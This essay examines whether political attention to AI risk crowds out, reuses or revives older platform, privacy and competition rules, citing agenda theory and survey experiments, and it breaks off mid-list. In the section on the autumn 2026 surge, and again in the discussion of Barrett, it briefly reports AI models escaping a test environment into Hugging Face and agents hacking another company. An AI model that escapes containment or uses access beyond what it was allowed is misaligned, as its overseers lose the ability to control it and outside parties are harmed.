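# Does attention to AI risk crowd out or build on earlier technology regulation?

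## Which technology rules came before AI policy, and what would crowding out look like?

Governments regulated digital technology for decades before artificial intelligence (AI) became a separate policy field. By the early 2020s, most of that work concerned platform governance, privacy or competition. Platform governance covers how social media, search engines and other online services handle content and users. Privacy rules give people rights over data about themselves. Competition law, which US lawyers call antitrust, restricts the abuse or build-up of market power. AI then rose quickly on the agenda, meaning the issues a legislature or government is seriously working on. The European Union adopted an AI Act in 2024, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models, and members of the US Congress held hearings on whether developers could keep control of their systems.

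Observers disagree about how attention to AI has affected older fields of technology regulation. Some think AI has crowded them out, meaning that attention to AI has reduced attention to fields such as privacy and platforms, or action on them. A legislature has limited agenda capacity, the amount of business it can handle in a period, so an hour of floor time used for AI cannot also go to privacy. Political scientists dispute how strict this limit is. Other observers point to AI laws that borrow from older ones, or to stalled bills that AI has revived. Testing these claims requires knowing which laws already existed and when attention to AI rose.

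### Platforms, privacy and competition

The EU has the most detailed platform rules. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to act against illegal content, let users contest the removal of their posts, and explain how their algorithms recommend material. Services with more than 45 million users in the EU must also draw up plans, subject to audit, to reduce the "systemic risks" they pose, such as disinformation or the abuse of minors. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* overview, 25 services are that large and can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

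Unlike the EU, the United States starts by protecting online services from liability. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, shields them from most lawsuits over what their users post and from suits over material they remove in good faith. Britain's approach is closer to the EU's. Its Online Safety Act requires social media and search companies to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The government's guide, *Online Safety Act*, explains that the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block a service.

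The central privacy law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over their personal data and limits what organizations may do with it. National authorities enforce it and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (Council of the EU, *Data protection regulation*). Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so states have written their own. These laws typically let residents see, correct, delete and move their data and opt out of its sale, and the state attorney general, rather than the individual, usually goes to court (Solove, 2026, *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*). Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a release from a trade association of technology firms, counts 23 states with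 such laws. Four of them (Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont) acted in 2026.

Competition law is much older than the internet, but the EU and Britain have added special rules for the largest technology companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers". These are platforms with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals' products, and they must let people remove pre-installed apps. The Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* overview lists seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide that a firm has "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write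 rules for that firm alone.

The United States has no counterpart to either regime. It relies on general antitrust statutes and on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which, according to its summary of its powers, may act against unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. Because a broken promise about data can count as deceptive, the FTC also does much of the work that privacy regulators do elsewhere.

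The dates of these laws limit what attention to AI can have displaced. The dates below come from the Council of the EU, the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025) and the British guides, including *How the UK's digital markets competition regime works*, except for those of the two oldest American statutes, which are a matter of record.

| Law | Enacted | Began to apply | What AI could have displaced since late 2022 |
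|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (US) | 1914 | 1914 | Enforcement |
| Section 230 (US) | 1996 | 1996 | Reform of the section |
| GDPR (EU) | April 2016 | May 2018 | Enforcement |
| State privacy laws (US) | From 2018 | Varies by state | Passage in later states; enforcement |
| DMA (EU) | September 2022 | May 2023 | Enforcement |
| DSA (EU) | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest services, February 2024 for others | Enforcement |
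| Online Safety Act (UK) | October 2023 | March and July 2025 | Final stages of passage; enforcement |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (UK) | 2024 | January 2025 | Passage; enforcement |

The EU adopted both of its main platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Any crowding out there would therefore have to appear as weaker enforcement of those laws or as new proposals that are never made. In the United States, the question is whether attention to AI risk has kept Congress from passing other technology laws, which is much harder to settle because bills fail for many reasons.

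### Three surges of attention to AI risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The surge of public interest that followed was as much about the product as about its dangers, so it is the least clear of the three surges as a sign of concern about risk.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies were among those who signed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that some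 researchers sharply criticized the March letter because they thought it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Other researchers dispute that criticism.

The third surge came in autumn 2026, prompted by events rather than forecasts. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and Anthropic had reported a similar scare. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned and accused them of gambling with people's lives. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). By 14 September the industry appeared poised to slow down, Ruwitch and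 Martínez reported in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (2026). On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. At the hearing, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, called for new AI rules and promoted a planned bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

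Researchers can compare the periods before and after each surge, but none of the surges is a clean experiment. ChatGPT's release and the spring warnings came only four to six months apart, too close for researchers to separate their effects in most legislative records. The 2026 surge is under three months old, which is enough time to change what politicians talk about but seldom what they enact. It also overlapped with the US midterm campaign. When Congress returned in mid-September, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, which is enough to explain why it didn't pass a privacy bill that month, whether or not AI had any effect.

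### Four possible relations

The claim that AI crowded out privacy law means that more would have happened on privacy if AI had drawn less attention. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to be indirect. If crowding out occurred, hearings, bills or cases in the older field would probably fall as attention to AI rises, and fall most where both subjects depend on the same committee, minister or team of regulators. Letters or testimony showing that officials shelved a privacy bill to write an AI bill would be better evidence than any trend. A decline that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would count against crowding out, as would an equal decline in subjects unrelated to technology.

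The Senate hearing of 30 September shows why a shared bottleneck matters for crowding out. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* identifies the host as a panel responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Privacy and antitrust bills go to other committees, so the hearing increased attention to AI but probably took almost nothing away from the older fields.

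Section 230 shows why the starting date matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) found that members of Congress had introduced dozens of proposals to amend the section since 2019, and that none had become law since a narrow exception for sex trafficking. Reform was stuck well before ChatGPT, so its continued failure is weak evidence that attention to AI crowded it out. A sharp drop in the number of attempts would be some evidence, and Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* can be used to follow them.

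AI policy may instead build on the earlier rules. Tool reuse means that AI rules take over concepts, procedures, legal powers or regulators from earlier law. Signs of reuse include copied definitions, cross-references, similar thresholds and fines, and an existing regulator with a new task. A new agency with powers unlike any before it would count against reuse. Drafting records that name the source would settle a case, which similar wording alone cannot do. For example, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable models because of their "systemic risk", a phrase the DSA applies to the largest platforms. But bank regulators were using the term long before either law.

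Reuse also depends on whether earlier law exists. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), a paper on the danger that AI agents will serve the platforms that run them instead of their users, considers data protection and antitrust law as indirect remedies. It also notes that the United States has no broad federal privacy law and, unlike the EU, no history of successful major antitrust action against platforms. If American AI rules borrow little from earlier law, this may be because Congress has passed little that they could build on.

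Revival is the case in which AI brings an older, stalled debate or law back into use. A bill that had sat untouched would gain new sponsors, a hearing or a vote, and its supporters would give AI as the reason. A possible example is the ACCESS Act, a US bill that would make large platforms let users move their data and connect rival services. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that AI agents give such legislation new appeal to both parties because they need access to platforms to act for their users. This explains why revival could happen, but doesn't show that it has. Senator Mark Warner first introduced a version of the bill in 2019, so its return in 2025 may have been routine. Reintroduction without progress, or with "AI" merely added to the title, is weak evidence of revival.

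Lastly, AI may have had no effect, with both fields changing for other reasons. Evidence for this would include older trends that continued unchanged through all three surges, and similar trends in places that paid AI much attention and places that paid it little. A change that coincided with a surge and had no other plausible explanation would be evidence against it. State privacy legislation has been too uneven to show a steady trend. After California passed its law in 2018, no other state passed one until 2021. About seven states acted in each of 2023 and 2024, none in 2025 and four in 2026. The two busiest years came right after ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against simple crowding out in state legislatures, though more states might otherwise have acted. The lull in 2025 fell between surges and may only mean that the most willing states had already passed their laws.

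News reports rarely show which of the four relations holds. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) reports that experts saw the midterms and other congressional priorities as obstacles to a federal privacy law. The midterms would have been an obstacle with or without AI, but the other priorities may well include AI. The four relations can also hold at the same time. AI can take up time in Congress while a state legislature writes AI into its privacy code, roughly as Delaware has done. *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a law firm's alert (Wiley, 2026), reports that Delaware's amended privacy act will require some companies to assess the impact of profiling used in automated decisions about people. A researcher could count that requirement as privacy regulation or as AI regulation, and the choice would change the totals.

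### Attention, new laws and enforcement

When AI takes up an institution's time, attention to other technology issues, new laws on them and enforcement can each decline without the others. Attention shifts fastest and is easiest to measure, by counting hearings, speeches or news stories. New laws take longer, so a lull in hearings one year may lead to one fewer bill two or three years later. Enforcement depends less on politicians' interest, because regulators have their own staff and often their own deadlines. The CMA, for instance, normally has nine months to decide whether a firm has strategic market status. It opened its first investigation, into Google's search business, on 14 January 2025, and opened investigations into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms eight days later.

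One could check whether enforcement has slowed by tracking cases opened, months to a decision, fines and staff. Official records are a place to start, such as the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), which covers the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Even a clear slowdown could have causes other than attention to AI, such as better compliance, lost court cases or pressure from foreign governments.

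### Concern about risk and the wish to win

So far, "attention to AI" has covered two different things. Politicians may attend to the risks of AI, which include both catastrophic risk (mass death, loss of human control or a comparable disaster) and present harms such as bias, fraud and loss of privacy. Or they may see AI as an opportunity and pursue AI promotion, meaning policy to speed up its development and use. The same news can prompt both responses. In September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer responded to the agent incidents by demanding a classified briefing on the testing of advanced models, while Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China.

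Concern about AI risk and promotion of AI may affect older rules in different ways. Concern about risk competes with privacy or platform work for time, but it can also provide new arguments for that work. Promotion gives governments a motive to loosen earlier laws. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to the GDPR and other digital laws, is a case to watch. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data while seeking to streamline AI training. A simple count of official activity would include the package as a rise in attention to privacy without showing whether it strengthened or weakened the rules.

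Researchers have to read policies as well as count them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents a tool that scores the text of an AI policy separately on safety and security, national security, industrial policy, antitrust, and civil and human rights. A bill can score high on both safety and industrial policy, which is useful because many bills pursue both. However, the scores don't show why legislators support a bill, since one who fears AI and one who wants to lead in it can vote for the same text.

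## Is political attention a fixed quantity?

An hour that a committee spends on AI doesn't necessarily reduce its time for privacy. The committee may have lengthened its calendar, taken the time from farm policy, or spent the hour on how AI companies use personal data, which is also a privacy issue. Whether AI crowds out older technology rules depends on how scarce attention is, and on whether related issues compete for it or share it.

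### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs used concern about the environment to illustrate a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in how the public responds to domestic problems. At first the public hardly notices the problem. Then people become alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it. Next they realize what real progress would cost, and then their interest gradually declines. In the final "post-problem" stage, the issue gets less attention than at its peak but usually more than at the start. Downs also thought issues compete for attention, with interest in one fading as others attract notice. So if AI hearings rise while platform hearings fall, the public may have tired of platforms before AI came along.

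Downs based his idea on impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times: the 1930s for agriculture, the 1940s for defense, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy. Activity fell after the peak decade but, in the areas they could compare, still averaged 66% higher than before it.

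Reorganization is a rough measure of attention. Peters and Hogwood note that the Army Corps of Engineers changed its approach to the environment with little change to its structure. Still, their result is a reason to expect privacy enforcement to outlast politicians' interest in privacy.

### Many issues in committee, few on the floor

Research on attention in legislatures usually starts from the work of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, political scientists who have tracked attention in US government since the late 1980s. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain that government can handle thousands of issues at once because each has its own community of committees, agencies and interest groups. These specialists mostly make small adjustments. Congress as a whole and the president take up high-profile issues one at a time, or a few at most. Lewallen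 (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, uses the term "serial shift" for the move from many issues at once to one at a time, which a legislature must make before it can decide anything.

Crowding out should therefore be weaker in committee than on the floor. In a year of alarm about AI, a subcommittee can hold as many privacy hearings as usual, but its bill can miss its only chance of a floor vote because the leadership scheduled other business that week.

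Conflict on the floor also affects committees. Lewallen found that issues with more disagreement at the decision stage also had more separate "views" attached by members to committee reports. The link was short-lived, and the evidence for it was strongest in three areas, including science and technology. A floor fight over AI might therefore increase conflict in committee work on technology, which could hurt a privacy bill that needs support from both parties.

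Policy often changes in bursts because legislatures tend to ignore a subject until something forces them to look. Baumgartner and Jones use the term punctuated equilibrium for this pattern of long stretches of small change broken by occasional large ones. In quiet periods, a settled group of specialists controls the subject and resists pressure for change. When outsiders take an interest, often because someone has redefined the issue, attention attracts more attention. In one of their examples, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. If AI policy follows this pattern, it could push other subjects aside within months, and yearly averages would hide the effect.

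The total amount of political attention can still change. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that time spent on one problem always comes out of the time available for others, but in their data the total varies considerably. Congress held about 1,700 hearings a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, then cut back sharply after Republicans won both chambers in 1994. Antitrust took up 10 to 20% of hearing days on business policy for most of the postwar period, but less than 5% after 1990, and had not recovered by the late 1990s. Antitrust can therefore lose most of its share of congressional attention for reasons unrelated to AI.

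### Zhu's zero-sum model

Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication researcher, put the strict version of the claim into an equation. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, treats the public agenda as zero-sum, so that an issue can gain attention only at the expense of others:

ΔP = b Σ (M × Q) − c Σ (N × P)

- ΔP is the change, from one week to the next, in the percentage of the public that names the main issue as the country's most important problem.
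- P is that percentage in the previous week.
- Q is the percentage that named a rival issue in the previous week.
- M is the number of news stories about the main issue in the previous week.
- N is the number of news stories about the rival in the previous week.
- Σ means that one adds up the result for every rival issue.
- b and c are numbers estimated from the data. They measure how strongly news wins people over to the main issue (b) and draws them away from it (c).

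The equation uses multiplication because news about the budget deficit can win over only people who are worried about something else, so its effect depends on how many of them there are. If nobody is worried about a war, deficit stories can't draw anyone away from that issue. The second half of the equation describes losses in the same way, since war stories can draw away only people who now worry about the deficit. An early version of the model suggested that studies that leave out rival issues overstate the effect of news coverage by 30 to 78%.

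Zhu tested the model on the three issues that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. The test used 16 national polls and weekly counts of stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news.

The deficit and the war competed for public concern, as the theory predicts. Deficit news drew people away from worrying about the war (a coefficient of 0.53), and war news had the reverse effect (0.47). Concern shifted toward the deficit around the government shutdown of October 1990, and toward the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again during the military buildup.

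By contrast, coverage of the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters often speculated about how either would affect the economy. Recession news seemed to reduce concern about the other two issues, though neither effect was statistically significant. Zhu calls this pattern one-way attraction.

Zhu concluded that competition is still the norm, since four of the six relationships ran in the predicted direction. Only two of those four were statistically significant, which is weak support for a general rule. The test also assumed that people moved only among these three issues, which accounted for about 40% of poll answers. Zhu estimated most of the weekly opinion figures by drawing straight lines between polls. Asking for the single most important problem also forces people to rank their worries, so some of the competition comes from the question. Zhu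 replied to this last objection that people who may name as many issues as they like still name no more than four or five on average.

News about AI could plausibly reduce concern about privacy or increase it. Stories about extinction might draw people's attention away from privacy, as war news drew it away from the deficit. Stories about companies training models on private messages would be more like war news that mentions the economy, and might make people more worried about privacy. We can't tell from totals for the whole public whether any individual changed their mind, which is one reason to also look at survey experiments.

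### How one issue can help another

Spillover means that attention to one issue makes action on a related issue more likely. DeGolia (2014), in *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains that this happens mainly because related issues take less effort to learn. A legislator who knows enough to write an air pollution bill already knows much of what a water pollution bill requires. Events can also connect subjects covered by separate laws. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, Congress debated both gun control and mental health.

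DeGolia tested the idea on energy and the environment, which people often think of together although different agencies handle them. He correlated each subject's yearly share of congressional hearings with the other's share of new laws. Energy hearings and environmental laws tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. That was higher than the correlation between energy hearings and energy laws (0.40). Environmental hearings had almost no correlation with energy laws (0.02). Energy laws and environmental laws were weakly correlated (0.31). Environmental laws had a stronger but negative correlation with laws on defense and foreign affairs (−0.58), which indicates a trade-off.

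These figures are consistent with the idea that attention to one issue increases attention to related issues and reduces attention to unrelated ones, but they can't establish it. Environmental policy barely existed before the 1960s, so any subject that grew or shrank over the same decades will correlate with it. Shares also have to add up to 100%, which makes some negative correlations unavoidable.

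DeGolia's tentative finding about committees is harder to reconcile with a theory of crowding out. Laws seemed to cluster more where committees had wide remits, and Energy and Commerce, which handles privacy bills, had one of the two widest in the House. If one committee deals with both AI and privacy, crowding out could be more likely because the committee has to divide its time between them, or less likely because its members learn about both at once.

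The political scientist John Kingdon's work gives another reason to expect attention to AI to help older technology bills. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and the political mood develop separately, and that major change becomes possible when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and a favorable mood come together. These moments, which Kingdon called policy windows, usually close quickly. Advocates often have a proposal ready years before the problem that gets it passed. AI may be that problem for a stalled privacy or platform bill, whose sponsors already have a text and so have a head start on anyone drafting an AI law from scratch. But several groups may try to use the same window, so one older bill may revive while another continues to wait.

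Legislators can also put a measure inside another bill. A privacy clause in a budget or an AI law, for example, in principle needs no floor time of its own. But an added clause can also use up floor time and delay unrelated business, as happened with the Senate's 2015 bill against human trafficking. *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones 2020) recounts that just before debate, Democrats noticed a clause restricting spending on abortion that had been in the text for two months. The fight that followed took up a series of procedural votes and delayed a vote on Loretta Lynch's nomination as attorney general. The bill eventually passed 99–0.

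### A worked example

A simple example shows how these mechanisms would look in a count of hearings. Suppose a committee holds 100 hearings a year, 30 of them on technology, and those 30 all cover the older topics of privacy, platforms and competition. Then AI takes 20 hearings.

| What happens | All hearings | AI hearings | Hearings on older technology topics | Older topics as a share of all hearings | Older topics as a share of technology hearings |
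|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30% | 100% |
| Technology stays at 30 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 33% |
| Technology grows to 50, and other subjects shrink | 100 | 20 | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| The committee adds 20 hearings | 120 | 20 | 30 | 25% | 60% |
| Technology stays at 30, but 12 AI hearings also cover privacy or platforms | 100 | 20 | 10, or 22 with the overlap | 10%, or 22% | 33%, or 73% |
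| The committee cuts its hearings to 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 33% | 50% |

Suppose a committee holds 100 hearings, 30 of them on older technology topics, and then takes up AI with 20 hearings. If technology stays limited to 30 hearings, AI crowds out two-thirds of the hearings on older topics. If technology grows to 50 hearings within the same total, the older topics keep all 30, and other areas such as transportation or housing lose 20. The older topics still fall from 100% to 60% of technology hearings, so a researcher who looked only at technology would wrongly report a loss. If the committee instead adds 20 hearings for AI, no topic loses any, but the older topics' share of all hearings still falls from 30% to 25%.

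The answer depends on how researchers code hearings that cover more than one topic. A hearing on deepfakes that spread through social media is about both AI and platforms. The older topics have 10 hearings if researchers give each hearing one label and 22 if they allow two. Even 22 may overstate attention to the older topics, since a three-hour hearing on deepfakes might include only ten minutes on platform rules.

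The last row shows the opposite error. The committee cuts its calendar to 60 hearings and gives 20 each to AI, the older technology topics and everything else. The older topics have a larger share than before but a third fewer hearings. Jones and Baumgartner draw two kinds of graph to deal with this, one that holds the total at 100% and one that lets it vary.

Even an accurate count of hearings doesn't separate those that consider solutions from those that don't. Lewallen and colleagues coded 21,830 congressional hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that only 44% dealt with a proposed solution. The rest explored a problem or checked on an existing program. In science and technology, the share dealing with solutions was 31%, and that share fell faster than in any other field. Hearings on what AI might do would take up committee time without moving a bill toward a floor vote.

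### What a causal test would need

To show that attention to AI crowded out older rules, a researcher would need a surge of attention with a clear date, a comparison group, and a check for other causes that affected both subjects.

The surge in attention to AI should be dated by an event outside the legislature. Baumgartner and colleagues couldn't tell whether press coverage, public concern or hearings drove the surge in crime policy, because each increased the others. Dating the AI surge by the number of AI hearings would raise the same problem. The release of ChatGPT is a better marker, since no legislature caused it.

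A comparison group shows what would probably have happened without AI. Suppose privacy hearings fall from 10 to 6 in a legislature that turns to AI, and from 10 to 8 in a similar one that ignores it. The estimated effect of AI is then two hearings, half of what the raw drop suggests. This estimate is valid only if AI did not affect the comparison group. Other subjects before the same committee can be a poor comparison group because AI may have taken time from them too. If privacy and telecommunications each lost four hearings to AI, comparing them would show no effect.

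A change of government is the most obvious common cause, because a new majority brings new chairs, new priorities and sometimes, as after the 1994 election, far fewer hearings. This problem affects the American record from the start, since Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Democrats kept the Senate, so comparing the two chambers provides a partial check. If privacy hearings fell only in the House, the new majority is the more likely explanation, but if they fell in both chambers, AI remains a possible one.

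## Do warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

Survey experiments avoid part of the dating problem because the researchers decide who sees a warning and when. They can test whether people who hear that AI might destroy humanity come to worry less about the damage it already does, which is one link in the crowding-out claim. This matters for older technology rules because many present harms, such as loss of privacy or abusive deepfakes, fall under privacy and platform law. If warnings of catastrophe make voters care less about these harms, legislators have less reason to act on them.

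### The distraction argument

Critics of the 2023 warnings of AI catastrophe said the warnings reduced concern about present harms. That June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called them a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacked attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, said a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention."

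An editorial in *Nature* that June argued that talk of doomsday benefits technology companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editorial as saying that such talk encourages nations to race for AI, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. According to the editorial, it also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about rules.

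In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that making extinction a "global priority" would draw effort away from privacy, biased decision systems and the effects of AI on workers, as well as from problems outside AI such as climate change. They reason that laws, research time and funding are limited, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Their account is close to Zhu's zero-sum model, but it covers legislators and funders as well as the public.

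Richards and colleagues also describe a conflict that would remain even if lawmakers had time for both issues. A government that fears losing control of AI may restrict the open release of models and training data, which could get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues would let research on catastrophic risk continue, but they don't want that risk ranked alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

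Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) feared that stories about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might distract from current issues.

The argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms came back in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and holds off government oversight. Barrett points out that they ask for national or even global rules, which are hard to get, although each company could slow its own work or adopt stricter tests right away. Barrett would start with guardrails against cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud, partly to prepare for more drastic measures later. Critics in 2023 mostly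 objected that the catastrophe was speculative, whereas Barrett begins with a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and objects to how the companies responded.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, suggests another reason companies might welcome talk of distant dangers. Profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so the danger costs investors nothing today, whereas a rule against chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions might cost them money.

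People in the industry have made the distraction argument too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges." Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. A company has a motive to play down catastrophe if it fears limits on its most advanced models, and to play it up if it fears privacy suits, but we can't tell from these motives whether anyone was distracted.

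### Three survey experiments

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a service that supplies research participants. Study 1 included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 included 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

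Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

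Participants then rated statements about AI's dangers and benefits. In Study 1 they rated "capability," meaning how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

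If the distraction argument is right, people who read about catastrophe should rate present harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the estimated effect of the catastrophe headlines, in points on the rating scale. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-value corrects for testing many hypotheses, which tends to produce some apparent effects by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

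| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
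| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also positive, though only the one from Study 1 remains statistically significant after the adjustment. If the warnings had any general effect on concern about present harms, they probably raised it slightly.

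The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, but that alone is no reason to dismiss it. However, the same people rated present harms as more likely, which isn't what we would expect if the warnings had distracted them, and Study 3 found no fall in impact. The Study 3 estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, calculated from its p-value, so a drop of 0.42 is hard to believe among Americans, although a small drop remains possible. Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it included no Britons and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one drawn at random.

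In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

People may react differently to five headlines than to months of news coverage. The rating scales also let participants express concern about everything at once, whereas the poll question in Zhu's study made respondents name a single most important problem. Hoes and Gilardi did ask questions that bear more directly on competition between issues, including how important people found other social issues and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI governance and policies. But their article reports effects only on capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether the warnings changed people's priorities or their support for regulation.

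Reactions to the experiments varied in how much they claimed. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the question as settled, and quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of AI doom, admitting he was wrong about distraction. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They think the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention, and the design of the experiments supports no broader conclusion.

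Warnings of extinction may also worry the public too little to distract it from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and found more concern about nearer harms than about extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Their study came before the agent incidents of 2026, which gave the public something more concrete to fear. Barrett describes a meeting in New Jersey that September at which constituents asked their member of Congress about both resource-hungry data centers and machines that improve themselves. One meeting proves little, but these constituents were evidently concerned about both.

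### Premises and early evidence

The distraction argument in its full form is about more than the public's feelings. Swoboda and colleagues set it out as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
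- It lets companies steer public debate toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.

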